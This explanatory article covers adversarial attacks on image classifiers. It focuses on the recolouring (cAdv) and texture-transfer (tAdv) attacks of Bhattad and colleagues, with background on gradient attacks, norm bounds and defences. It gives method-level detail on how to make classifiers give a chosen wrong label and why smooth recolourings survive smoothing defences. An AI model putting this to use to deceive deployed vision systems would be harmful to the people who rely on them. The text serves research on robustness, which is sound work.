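# Colour and texture transfer as adversarial perturbations against image classifiers and captioners

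## What are recoloured and retextured adversarial images?

Recoloured and retextured adversarial images are photographs whose colours or surface textures someone has altered so that an image-recognition model gets them wrong, while a person still sees the same object. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), Bhattad, Chong and colleagues recoloured a photograph of a car on a grey road using a colourisation network, a program that adds colour to black-and-white pictures. The road came out blue, and the model under attack labelled the image "tench", a freshwater fish. Bhattad and colleagues had chosen that label beforehand. They gave the network no guidance about which colour belonged where, and they call the resulting colours unrealistic. The car kept its shape and position, and a person would still recognise it, so colour evidently affects the model's answers.

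The model in this example is a classifier. It takes in a picture as three numbers per pixel, for the intensities of red, green and blue, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, is therefore 150,528 numbers. The classifier returns a probability for each of its classes, and the class with the highest probability is its answer. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in most of this research, has 1,000 classes, including tench. The probabilities must add up to one, so an ordinary classifier always picks a class, and if the probability of "car" falls, the probability of at least one other class must rise.

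A captioner returns a sentence instead of a label. It usually builds the sentence one word at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, given the picture and the words so far. Bhattad and colleagues attacked captioners as well as classifiers.

### How an attacker finds the error

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model errs on it while a person still gives it the right label. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the term more narrowly in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning: the altered input should be similar to the original, for instance by some measure of distance. NIST files such inputs under evasion attacks, which leave a finished model as it is and change only what goes into it. (Poisoning attacks, by contrast, tamper with the training.)

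Attackers rarely find these inputs by trial and error. They reuse the machinery that trained the model. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the right answer a low probability. The gradient of the loss shows, for each weight, which direction of change raises the loss and how steeply. An attacker holds the weights still and computes the gradient with respect to the picture, which shows for each of the 150,528 numbers whether a slight increase would push the model towards error or away from it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made a one-step recipe of this, the fast gradient sign method:

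$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $\theta$ the weights, $y$ the correct label and $L$ the loss. Every number in the picture moves up or down by the same small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss. This is an untargeted attack, since any wrong answer will do. For a targeted attack the attacker chooses a wrong label $t$ and goes downhill towards it, a variant that the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets beside the first:

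$$x' = x - \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)\big)$$

The one-step method produced the best-known image in the field, a panda that a classifier labels "gibbon" after a change too faint to see. The car classified as a tench came from a targeted attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect of faint changes to the large number of inputs. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of $n$ input numbers by a weight and adding up the results. If the weights have average size $m$, and each input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score moves by $\epsilon m n$. With $n = 150{,}528$, an average weight size of 0.01, and a step of 1/255, the smallest that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store, the score moves by about 5.9. In a simple two-class model, that is enough to turn odds of 100 to 1 for the right answer into more than 3 to 1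 against it. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers keep them close to linear to make them easier to train, and the attack worked on them. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The step there was much larger, $\epsilon = 0.25$. A person can see a change of that size but can still read the digits easily, because they are nearly pure black and white.

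One step is quick but crude. Later attacks take many smaller steps, and some search for the least change that will do. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, trace the second kind back to Szegedy and colleagues, who first described adversarial examples in image classifiers and who minimised a sum of two terms:

$$c \cdot \lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{loss}(x')$$

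The first term keeps the new picture close to the old one, the second pushes the model towards the wrong answer, and $c$ sets the balance between them. Recolouring and retexturing attacks keep a term like the second but change the first, so they need something other than closeness in pixel values to keep the picture coherent.

All of these recipes use the model's gradients, so they require access to the model. An attack that uses the gradients of the model it is meant to mislead (the victim model) is a white-box attack. NIST defines white-box attacks as assuming full knowledge of the system, including its training data. It calls this a very strong assumption, which serves to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker can at most submit pictures and see the model's outputs. Such an attacker can still exploit the fact that adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a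 picture made against one model also misleads another that the attacker never had access to. Carlini and Wagner describe the usual method, which is to train a substitute model, attack it, and use the resulting pictures against the victim model.

The obvious defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and adds the attacked pictures, with their correct labels, to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and attacked digits equal weight in training, and the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on digits with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86% to 90% of the attacked ones. Attacks also still transferred, though less often, as digits made against the undefended network fooled the defended one 19.6% of the time. But the defended network was trained against only one kind of change,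 at one size, which does not prepare a model for other changes, such as a road recoloured blue.

### Measuring the size of a change

For most of the field's history, "small" meant small by an $L_p$ norm. If $v$ is the list of differences between the new picture and the old, then

$$\lVert v \rVert_p = \Big(\sum_i |v_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Three versions are in common use. $L_0$ counts how many entries differ, though for colour pictures researchers usually count pixels. It is not covered by the formula and, strictly speaking, is not a norm. $L_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest single difference. If one pixel in a grey picture of four pixels gets brighter by 0.4 and the others don't change, $L_0$ is 1, and $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ are both 0.4. If all four get brighter by 0.1, $L_0$ is 4, $L_2$ is $\sqrt{4 \times 0.01} = 0.2$ and $L_\infty$ is 0.1. The second change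 is larger than the first by $L_0$ but smaller by the other two. A norm-bounded attack must keep its changes below a fixed size by one of these measures.

Norms are appealing because a computer can check them. If the bound is tight enough, the correct label cannot have changed, so no person needs to look at the picture. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should not respond to differences smaller than 1/255, because a camera that stores 8 bits per value discards them.

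A tiny norm guarantees that the picture looks the same, but a large norm does not mean that it looks different. Raising the blue value of every pixel in a 224 by 224 photograph by 0.1 makes it look much like the same scene photographed in the shade, but it changes all 50,176 pixels and gives an $L_2$ distance of 22.4. Painting a black square of 10 by 10 pixels on a white part of the original changes only 100 pixels and gives a smaller $L_2$ distance, about 17.3, though the square might completely hide a distant bird. The tint is smaller than the square in $L_\infty$ (0.1 compared with 1). But 0.1 is about 25 steps on the 255-step scale, and $L_\infty$ limits in ImageNet research are commonly 4 or 8 steps, so the tint would exceed those limits too.

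Carlini and Wagner, whose own attacks all minimise one of these norms, concede that "no distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity". Bhattad and colleagues compared one setting of their recolouring attack with a conventional attack that takes repeated small gradient steps. The largest change to any value was 0.448 for recolouring and 0.347 for the conventional attack. The recoloured pictures nevertheless scored better with viewers, at 0.473 against 0.332, where 0.5 would mean that people chose the altered picture as often as the untouched one. The comparison slightly favours recolouring, since 0.347 is far beyond the sizes at which the conventional attack is hard to see, but it is still reasonable evidence that ranking pictures by this norm gives different results from ranking them by human judgement.

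### Separating colour from lightness

Red, green and blue values are an awkward description for anyone who wants to change colour and nothing else, because each of the three also affects how bright a pixel looks. The CIELAB colour space, which the International Commission on Illumination adopted in 1976, splits the information differently. $L$ is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The value $a$ runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and $b$ from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). When $a$ and $b$ are both zero, the pixel is grey. (This $L$ has nothing to do with the $L$ of the norms, or with the loss.) The conversion goes by way of three intermediate quantities, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, of which $Y$ is luminance, the physical counterpart of brightness:

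$$L = 116\, f(Y/Y_n) - 16$$
$$a = 500\,\big[f(X/X_n) - f(Y/Y_n)\big]$$
$$b = 200\,\big[f(Y/Y_n) - f(Z/Z_n)\big]$$

The subscript $n$ marks the values for white, and $f$ is a cube root except very near black. Lightness $L$ depends only on $Y$, so an attacker can change $a$ and $b$ while keeping $L$ fixed at every pixel. This leaves the black-and-white version of the image almost unchanged.

A patch of mid-grey road with $L = 50$ has red, green and blue values of about 0.47. Changing only $b$, to −40, makes them roughly 0.21, 0.48 and 0.73, a clear blue of the same lightness. The largest change is about 0.27, or 68 steps out of 255, which no customary norm bound would allow. The cracks in the asphalt and the shadow under the car remain because they are differences in lightness. The change also preserves most of what people use to make out an object, including outlines, shading and the folds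 of a surface.

Changing an image's colours while keeping its lightness fixed preserves most boundaries, but it can lose those that exist only in colour. A red berry and the green leaf behind it can have the same lightness, so a new set of colours can merge them. New colours can also create an edge where there was none. The lightness itself can shift a little too, because some combinations of $L$, $a$ and $b$ correspond to no colour that a screen can show, and software changes the lightness slightly when it forces them back into range.

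The colourisation network in the car example works in this space. It receives only the $L$ values and fills in $a$ and $b$, so an attacker can greatly change the car's colours without redrawing it. The small repeating patterns of a surface, such as fur or woven cloth, consist largely of differences in lightness. An attack that brings in a new texture therefore has to change $L$, which recolouring leaves alone, and must find another way to keep the object recognisable.

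### From norm-bounded to unrestricted attacks

By 2018, some of the researchers who had developed the literature on norm-bounded perturbations were dissatisfied with it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for concrete security situations in which an attacker would be limited to small-norm perturbations, and found few in the literature. They pointed out that the early work on small perturbations was not motivated by security. They argued that researchers should either widen the range of inputs an attacker may use or give a more specific reason for studying small changes.

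Two months later, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) took the first of those options in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* and proposed a contest. Defenders would submit a model that classifies pictures as birds or bicycles and may also abstain. Attackers would have full access to the model and could submit any image, not only test photographs with small modifications, as Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* stresses. An attack would succeed if every human judge agreed on what the picture showed and the model confidently gave the other answer. A defence had to survive 90 days to win the main prize. To prevent a model from winning by abstaining too often, the rules also required 80% accuracy on a private set of clean images.

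Human judges replace the norm in this scheme. Because they are slow and cost money, the proposal limited each team to ten attacks a day. The contest seems never to have got past its warm-up round of fixed attacks. The project page for *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* lists a December 2019 defence by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato with a perfect score on every warm-up attack, but still lists the contest itself as in preparation.

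The name still caught on, with a somewhat narrower meaning. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), the report on a later contest, uses it for "large and visible modifications" that don't change how a human observer interprets the image. An unrestricted attack in this sense can change pixels by any amount, but it starts from a real photograph and must keep the content recognisable by some means other than limiting those changes.

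The paper by Bhattad and colleagues belongs to this narrower kind. They posted the first version on 12 April 2019 as *Big but Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations via Semantic Manipulation*, but ICLR 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, lists the paper under its present title. "Imperceptible" was a bold word for changes this large, since it means more than that the object stays recognisable. The revised abstract claims that the pictures look photorealistic to people, which is easier to defend because a picture can look real even when the changes are noticeable. Of the paper's two attacks, cAdv steers the colourisation network and tAdv moves a picture's texture towards that of an image from another class.

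## How can a colourisation network be made to mislead a classifier?

A black-and-white photograph can be coloured in many plausible ways. An umbrella could have been red, green or navy blue, and a viewer who never saw the original would accept any of them. Bhattad and colleagues hypothesised that a given classifier would get at least one of a photograph's natural colourings wrong. To search for it, they needed a program that produced natural colours and that they could steer towards different colourings. They found one in *Real-Time User-Guided Image Colorization with Learned Deep Priors*, a computer graphics paper in which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2017) built a colourisation network that lets people colour old photographs with a few clicks.

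### The colourisation network

The network takes three grids as input, each matching the picture pixel for pixel. The first holds the lightness values. The second holds the colour hints, which are the $a$ and $b$ values a user has chosen at a few points, with zeros everywhere else. The third is a mask, which is 1 wherever the user placed a hint and 0 elsewhere. The mask is needed because $a = b = 0$ is grey, so without it the network could not distinguish a grey hint from no hint. The network outputs an $a$ and a $b$ value for every pixel.

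Training data were easy to get, because any colour photograph splits into a lightness grid, which the network receives, and a colour grid, which it learns to predict. Zhang and colleagues used 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and simulated the user's clicks by revealing the average colour of small patches, from 1 by 1 to 9 by 9 pixels. The patches were mostly near the middle of the picture, where they expected users to click, and their number varied at random, with an average of seven or eight. For 1% of the pictures they revealed every colour, to teach the network to copy hints when it has them all. They chose a loss that gives rather muted colours where the right colour is uncertain, because they found it more pleasing to start with a cautious colouring that the user can liven up than with a vivid one full of mistakes.

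The trained network spreads a hint's colour through a region and stops at the region's edge. In one test, Zhang and colleagues gave it a grey square on a black one, with a single blue hint in the middle, and the grey square turned blue. When they put a blue hint and a red hint in the same square, the network drew a crooked seam between the two colours. Zhang and colleagues point out that colour in natural images almost never changes without a change in lightness, so the training photographs contained few cases like this. Hints can also spread too far, and in one photograph the colours a user had picked for a pair of jeans leaked into the background.

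The network's colours do not always look natural, even without an attack. Zhang and colleagues asked 28 novices to colour photographs with it, spending one minute on each. They then showed other people each result and the real photograph for one second each. The viewers mistook the artificial colouring for the real one 30.0% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they could not tell the two apart. The figure was 18.6% for colourings made without any hints.

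The network also doesn't copy its hints exactly. Zhang and colleagues measured the error on 1,000 photographs as a signal-to-noise ratio. Their figures imply a typical error of about 6% of the full range without hints and about 1.3% when the network is given the true colour of every pixel. The second figure is roughly 3 steps out of 255, not far below the limit of 4 or 8 steps usually set for norm-bounded attacks on ImageNet. Passing a photograph through the network therefore changes it by an amount that would count in research on norm-bounded attacks, even without an attack.

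Zhang and colleagues used a side branch of the network to suggest colours to the user. They divided the plane of $a$ and $b$ values into squares of 10 by 10 units and kept the 313 that correspond to displayable colours. For each pixel, the side branch gives a probability to each of these squares. On a patch of vegetation, most of the probability goes to various greens, while on a parrot it spreads over many colours. Bhattad and colleagues instead used the spread of the probabilities to identify which parts of a picture they could recolour without making it look odd.

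### Changing the network's weights

An attacker can make the colourisation network produce misleading colours by changing its weights or by changing its inputs. Bhattad and colleagues tried both. For the weights, they solved

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; J_{adv}\big(F(C(X_L, X_{ab}, M;\, \theta)),\, t\big)$$

In the formula, $C$ is the colourisation network, with weights $\theta$. The network takes the lightness grid $X_L$, the hints $X_{ab}$ and the mask $M$ as inputs. $F$ is the victim model, and $t$ is the wrong label that the attacker wants. $J_{adv}$ is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that $F$ gives to $t$. If that probability is 0.01, the loss is 4.6, and if it is 0.9, the loss is 0.1. The expression $\arg\min_\theta$ means the weights that make the loss smallest.

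The formula omits the conversion back to RGB. $C$ returns only $a$ and $b$, so the attacker's program has to combine them with the lightness and convert the result to RGB before $F$ can classify it. Gradients pass through this conversion, so the program can backpropagate the loss through $F$ and the colourised picture to the weights of $C$. It updates only those weights and keeps $F$ fixed.

This is the same operation that trained the colourisation network, but with a different loss. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the weights until the network's colours matched the real colours of more than a million photographs. The attack adjusts them until the classifier gives one photograph one wrong label, and its loss does not include the real colours. What the network learned about which colours suit which things is stored only in its weights, so the attack overwrites it. The car labelled as a tench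 came from this version. Bhattad and colleagues also used a photograph of a pretzel to make pictures that the classifier labelled as a merganser (a duck), a golf cart, an umbrella and a sandbar.

Bhattad and colleagues found this version the easiest to optimise, but it did not give them realistic colours. Measures that later worked, such as anchoring parts of the picture with true colours, had no effect here because the network learned to produce the misleading colours anyway. These colours often resembled those of the target class.

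### Changing the hints and the mask

The alternative leaves the weights as they are and changes what goes into the network:

$$M^*, X_{ab}^* = \arg\min_{M,\, X_{ab}}\; J_{adv}\big(F(C(X_L, X_{ab}, M;\, \theta)),\, t\big)$$

This formula differs from the earlier one only in the symbols under $\arg\min$. Like a user of Zhang and colleagues' network, the attacker can now place hints but cannot change the network itself. The attacker keeps adjusting the hints until the classifier gives the wrong label. Whatever the hints are, the fixed weights spread their colours through regions and stop at edges, and where there are no hints, they supply a colour that the training photographs made likely. Bhattad and colleagues call this version cAdv in their experiments. Changing the hints and the mask one at a time also worked, but it took much longer and gave slightly worse pictures.

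Fixed weights do not guarantee natural colours, however. Zhang and colleagues had tested their network with hints that contradicted its training, and three green hints on an actor's face were enough to turn the face green. The formula contains no term that rewards closeness to the real colours, so if a green face gave the lowest loss, it would be the solution. The attacks that Carlini and Wagner described use a distance term to keep the image close to the original. In cAdv, closeness depends instead on the colours the network has learned to produce, the hints from which the search starts, and the moment at which it stops. *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space* (2020), which presents a rival attack, likewise describes cAdv as a method without any bound that the attacker controls through the number and locations of the hints. It also objects, fairly, that the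 colourisation process is not transparent. What a deep network did with fifty hints cannot be described as briefly as what a colour filter did to a picture.

### Which colours to keep

A norm-bounded attack can afford to change every pixel because no pixel changes much. Changes as large as those of cAdv would be jarring if they fell just anywhere. Most people would not look twice at a green umbrella, but a green road would strike them as odd. Bhattad and colleagues therefore wanted to keep the colours of things that have one usual colour and let the attack alter the rest. They measured how settled a pixel's colour is by the entropy of the side branch's probabilities:

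$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of colour bin $i$. Entropy is zero when one colour has all the probability, and it is largest when every colour is equally likely.

Suppose a colourisation network assigns probabilities to four colour bins. At a pixel of road, it gives grey a probability of 0.97 and the other three colours 0.01 each. Grey contributes $-0.97 \ln 0.97 \approx 0.03$ to the entropy and each of the others contributes $-0.01 \ln 0.01 \approx 0.046$, for a total of about 0.17 nats. At a pixel of umbrella, where each colour has a probability of 0.25, the entropy is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats. Because the road has the lower entropy, the attack anchors it with its true colour and leaves the umbrella free to change.

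With the real 313 bins, the maximum entropy is $\ln 313 \approx 5.75$ nats. The low values are also higher than in the example, because Zhang and colleagues trained the side branch on softened targets, which spread each true colour over its ten nearest bins. Even a confident prediction therefore has an entropy of about 1.3 nats. As long as the umbrella's four colours lie far apart, the softening adds roughly this amount to both the road and the umbrella, so it doesn't change their order, which is all the attack uses.

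Single pixels are too small a unit for deciding what to keep, so Bhattad and colleagues group them first:

1. They smooth the photograph's true $a$ and $b$ values with a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. The filter replaces each colour by a weighted average of the colours around it, in which a pixel 3 steps away counts about 61% as much as the central one and a pixel 6 steps away about 14%. This removes specks.
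2. They sort the pixels into 8 clusters by colour with K-means, an algorithm that places 8 centres among the $(a, b)$ values, assigns each pixel to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats the last two operations until little changes.
3. They average the entropy over the pixels of each cluster and rank the clusters from the least to the most ambiguous.
4. They pick 50 locations from the $k$ least ambiguous clusters and give the network the photograph's true colour at each of them as a hint.

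The subscript in each variant's name is the value of $k$. In cAdv$_1$ all 50 hints lie in the least ambiguous cluster, and in cAdv$_4$ they lie in the four least ambiguous clusters. In a photograph of an umbrella on a wet street, cAdv$_1$ might anchor only the asphalt, while cAdv$_4$ might also anchor the sky and a row of trees.

This procedure has two weaknesses. First, k-means groups pixels here by colour alone, so a grey coat and a grey road can land in the same cluster and share one average entropy, even though a coat could be any colour. The clusters often coincide with objects, but they don't have to. Second, entropy measures how well the colourisation network can predict a colour from the lightness, which can differ from how strange another colour would look to a person. If the network were unsure about the colour of bananas, the attack could turn one blue.

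### How many hints

Using 50 hints is a compromise, because each true-colour hint pulls the result towards the original photograph, which limits odd colours but also removes some of the variety that the attack depends on. Bhattad and colleagues show the same pictures attacked with 25, 50, 100 and 500 hints, all with merganser as the target and $k = 4$. With few hints, the network must generate colours for large parts of the picture, and the attack can push these far from natural ones. As the number of hints rises, the colours come closer to those of the photograph.

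Pictures made with 500 hints often came out unrealistic, although one would expect that many true colours to give the most faithful result. Bhattad and colleagues attribute this to the optimisation having trouble matching hundreds of true colours while keeping enough wrong colour to change the label. The experiments of Zhang and colleagues support this explanation indirectly. During training their network rarely received as many as 50 hints (fewer than one picture in 500, apart from the 1% with every colour revealed), yet its error kept falling when they tested it with up to 500 true colours at random points. The number of hints alone therefore cannot be the problem, and the trouble must come from the attack's attempt to work around them. The seam between the blue and the red hint suggests that where true-colour hints sit close together, any misleading colour has to fit between them, and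 the network then draws colour boundaries across surfaces that have none.

The number of clusters involves the same trade-off. Bhattad and colleagues compared $k = 4$, 6 and 8, with 50 hints each and golf cart as the target class. Spreading the hints over more clusters gave less varied colours that were closer to the original. Based partly on looking at the images, they judged 4 clusters and 50 hints the best balance of variety, realism and attack strength, and they used 50 hints in all later experiments.

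### Running the search

Starting from these hints, the attacker's program repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the hints and the mask, and adjusts both. Bhattad and colleagues use Adam, a standard optimiser that scales each number's step according to the recent size of its gradient. Each number therefore moves by roughly the learning rate, here $10^{-4}$, at every step, whether its gradient is large or small.

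Bhattad and colleagues define the mask as binary, but an entry that can only be 0 or 1 cannot be changed in such small steps. They do not explain how their optimisation deals with this. Two common solutions are to let mask entries take any value, or to keep and update an unrounded copy of the mask and round it whenever the network needs one. Rounding seems unlikely with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, because an entry would need about 5,000 steps in the same direction to get from 0 to 0.5 and flip. Fractional values would cause no technical trouble, since the colourisation network only multiplies and adds its inputs. A mask entry of 0.03 would then act as a very faint hint.

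If the program works that way, the phrase "50 hints" is misleading, because the formula minimises over the whole of both grids rather than only the 50 chosen locations. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 100,352 hint values and 50,176 mask values, or 150,528 numbers in total, as many as in the picture. The attack can therefore adjust as many numbers as a conventional attack on the pixels, and many tiny changes can add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues described for pixels. But these numbers affect the classifier only through the colourisation network, which turns them into two colour values per pixel and cannot change the lightness. The fixed network also receives inputs unlike those in its training, where every mask entry was 0 or 1, so it might produce plausible colours less reliably than it does for an ordinary user.

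The search ends when the classifier gives the target label and its confidence has changed by no more than 0.05 since the previous step. If the target's probability goes from 0.15 to 0.38, 0.57, 0.66 and 0.69, the target is certainly the classifier's answer at 0.57, but the search continues because the last gain was 0.19. It stops at 0.69, after a gain of 0.03. An attack that looks for the smallest sufficient change would have stopped as soon as the label flipped. The rule of Bhattad and colleagues continues the search while confidence is rising quickly, which leaves many pictures some way past the boundary between the two labels. The rule has less effect when confidence rises slowly. If the probability rises by 0.01 at a time, the search ends as soon as the target becomes the most probable label.

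### How often the attack succeeds

Bhattad and colleagues tested cAdv on three standard ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG19. All three are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. The attacks were targeted and white-box, and used photographs that the models had classified correctly.

| Victim model | Ordinary accuracy | Success of cAdv$_1$ | Success of cAdv$_4$ |
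|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.15% | 99.72% | 99.78% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.65% | 99.89% | 99.83% |
| VGG19 | 74.24% | 99.89% | 100.00% |

At worst, the attack failed on about 3 pictures in 1,000. Anchoring four clusters instead of one made no real difference to the success rate, since the two columns differ by about as much as the paper's two figures for cAdv$_4$ on ResNet-50 (99.78% in one place and 99.83% in another). But the extra anchoring limits the colour changes, and pictures with larger changes hold up better against defences and other models, though viewers find them slightly less realistic.

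Rates this close to 100% are normal for white-box attacks. In the same study, a conventional attack with repeated small gradient steps reached 100% on ResNet-50, and Carlini and Wagner's attack reached 98.85%. cAdv's result is new because the attack could produce almost any label it aimed for despite its constraints. It left the lightness of every pixel unchanged, worked through a colourisation network built by others, and started from the true colours of the most predictable parts of the picture. For these three classifiers, changes of colour alone are evidently enough to cause a chosen error.

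The evidence covers a narrow range of pictures. All the photographs came from ten ImageNet classes, which Bhattad and colleagues had picked to be sufficiently different from one another. This makes the test more demanding in one respect, since it should be harder to make a classifier mistake a pretzel for a golf cart than one breed of terrier for another. But ten classes are only 1% of ImageNet's thousand, and colour matters more for some classes than for others. The colourisation network had also learned from ImageNet, as had the classifiers. It is an open question how well the method would work on other kinds of photograph, such as satellite images, or on X-rays, which have no natural colours.

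The evidence is weaker for vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and compute how each patch relates to the others. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Sahay adapted cAdv to these models by replacing the colourisation network with ColTran, a colouring program that is itself a transformer. He reports success rates of 92.0% to 93.1% on three vision transformers. The rate was 90.0% on a hybrid of a transformer and a ResNet-50, with the original cAdv method aimed at the convolutional part. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Bhattad and colleagues, because Sahay ran both targeted and untargeted attacks and counts any misclassification as a success, which is easier to achieve than a chosen label. His update rule also adds the sign of a gradient to the picture itself, much as conventional attacks do, and the paper omits the detailed algorithm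 that would show how ColTran shapes the result. The results are some evidence that vision transformers are vulnerable to this family of attacks, but they don't show that these models resist recolouring any better or worse than convolutional networks do.

### Smooth changes

Subtracting the original photograph from the attacked one shows what the attack added. For most norm-bounded attacks, the difference looks like static because neighbouring pixels change almost independently. Bhattad and colleagues found that the differences made by cAdv are locally smooth and low-frequency, meaning they vary slowly from one pixel to the next. For example, an umbrella's panel shifts towards green more or less uniformly, and the shift ends at the panel's edge.

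The perturbations are smooth because of how the colourisation network was trained. In photographs, colour is usually even within an object and changes at its outline, where the lightness generally changes too. A network trained to reproduce such colours produces smooth ones almost regardless of its hints, so the difference between two of its colourings of the same picture is also smooth. Conventional attacks apply the gradient directly to the pixels, so the gradient's irregularities appear in the picture. Sahay saw the same smoothness in his pictures and attributes it to the later stages of ColTran, which enlarge a coarse colouring and remove its roughness.

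The smoothness helps to explain why such large changes can look natural. People are used to seeing a colour fill a surface and stop at its border, as the new colour does. The smoothness also makes defences that smooth or compress a picture poorly suited to removing a recolouring. If an attack alternately raises and lowers the blue values in a row of pixels by 0.02, averaging each pixel with its neighbour removes the change completely. But if the attack raises the blue value of the whole row by 0.2, the averaging leaves the change intact, although it is ten times as large.

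## How can texture transfer be made to mislead a classifier?

tAdv, the other attack of Bhattad and colleagues, changes the fine patterns that cAdv leaves alone, such as the weave of a cloth or the grain of a plank. One of their examples starts from a photograph of a beacon, which is ImageNet's name for a lighthouse, and aims at the label "nautilus", a sea animal with a striped spiral shell. The attack takes a second photograph, which may itself show a nautilus, and shifts the texture of the lighthouse picture towards it. The lighthouse stays where it was, but the classifier answers "nautilus".

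The texture attack changes the photograph's pixels directly, without the colourisation network used in the colour attack. It uses a pretrained VGG19 to measure texture.

### Texture as a set of statistics

Moving one picture's texture towards another's requires a measure of how different the two textures are. In *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) compared statistics of the features inside a trained network. Comparing pixels does not work, because two photographs of a gravel path taken a metre apart have the same texture but differ at almost every pixel.

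VGG19 passes a picture through 16 layers of small filters. Each filter produces a grid of responses, called a feature map, with high values wherever the picture locally matches the pattern that the filter has learned to detect. Filters in the first layers respond to small patterns, such as edges and spots. Five times along the way, the network halves the width and height of its grids, so later filters cover larger parts of the picture. For each pair of filters $i$ and $j$ in a layer $l$, Gatys and colleagues multiply the two responses at every position $p$ and add up the products:

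$$G^{l}_{ij} = \sum_p f^{l}_{i,p}\, f^{l}_{j,p}$$

The resulting table is a Gram matrix. An entry is large if the two patterns are often strong in the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, the table does not record where those places are.

To test the description, Gatys and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted its pixels until its Gram matrices matched those of a sample texture. With matrices from the lowest layer alone, the result had little structure. When they added layers up to the fourth halving, it was almost indistinguishable from the sample, except for very regular patterns such as brick walls. When the sample was an ordinary photograph, the result kept small areas intact but lost their arrangement. The method failed on a network with random weights, so it relies on what the network has learned. Researchers still use this description, and *Perceptual misalignment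 of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) examines it across a range of networks.

Another experiment in the same work suggests why texture might be a good target for an attack. Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier to name the objects in ImageNet photographs from Gram matrices alone. Using the matrix from VGG19's last pooling layer, the classifier had the correct class among its top five guesses 87.7% of the time, compared with 88.6% for the full network. The Gram matrix therefore keeps nearly everything VGG19 uses to name an object, even though it discards the object's layout. If an attacker can make an image's Gram matrix more like those of another class, the predicted label should tend to change to that class.

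### Statistics that link two layers

Some textures consist of small elements arranged into large ones. Yeh and Tang (2018), in *Improved Style Transfer by Respecting Inter-layer Correlations*, give the example of white spots that lie along long curves. The spots register in an early layer and the curves in a later one. Gram matrices computed within each layer can ensure that a new picture has the right amount of both, but they do not directly require the spots to lie on the curves. Yeh and Tang therefore multiplied features from two different layers, and Bhattad and colleagues adopted the same cross-layer Gram matrix:

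$$G^{m,n}_{ij}(I) = \sum_p f^{m}_{i,p}(I)\; \mathcal{U}f^{n}_{j,p}(I)$$

Here $I$ is a picture, $f^{m}_{i,p}$ is the response of filter $i$ in layer $m$ at position $p$, and $f^{n}_{j,p}$ is the same for filter $j$ in the later layer $n$. Layer $n$ has a coarser grid, so $\mathcal{U}$ enlarges its response maps to match layer $m$'s grid before the multiplication.

Take a tiny picture with three positions and two filters per layer. In layer $m$, the first filter gives (1, 0, 2) and the second (0, 1, 1). In layer $n$, after enlargement, the first gives (1, 1, 0) and the second (0, 2, 1). The entry for the first filter of each layer is $1 \times 1 + 0 \times 1 + 2 \times 0 = 1$, and the full matrix is

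$$G^{m,n} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Swapping the first and third positions in both layers leaves the matrix unchanged, because the same products are added in a different order. Swapping them in layer $n$ alone gives a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (2, 2). So the matrix records which small patterns occur with which larger ones, but not where in the picture they occur.

In a real network, the statistics are not fully independent of layout. A single response in a late layer depends on a large part of the image, so the arrangement within that part affects the statistics. Gatys and colleagues also found that some VGG19 filters respond only along the image border, so the matrices contain a little information about position.

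The attack uses five layers of VGG19, the first in each of the network's five blocks. They have 64, 128, 256, 512 and 512 filters, and pairing each layer with the next gives four cross-layer matrices with 434,176 entries in total. These impose more constraints than the five within-layer matrices, which have only 305,888 distinct entries because each matrix is symmetric ($G_{ij} = G_{ji}$). Yeh and Tang count the duplicates too, which gives 610,304 within-layer entries, and so conclude that the cross-layer version achieves more with fewer constraints. The additional constraints may be part of the reason the cross-layer version works better.

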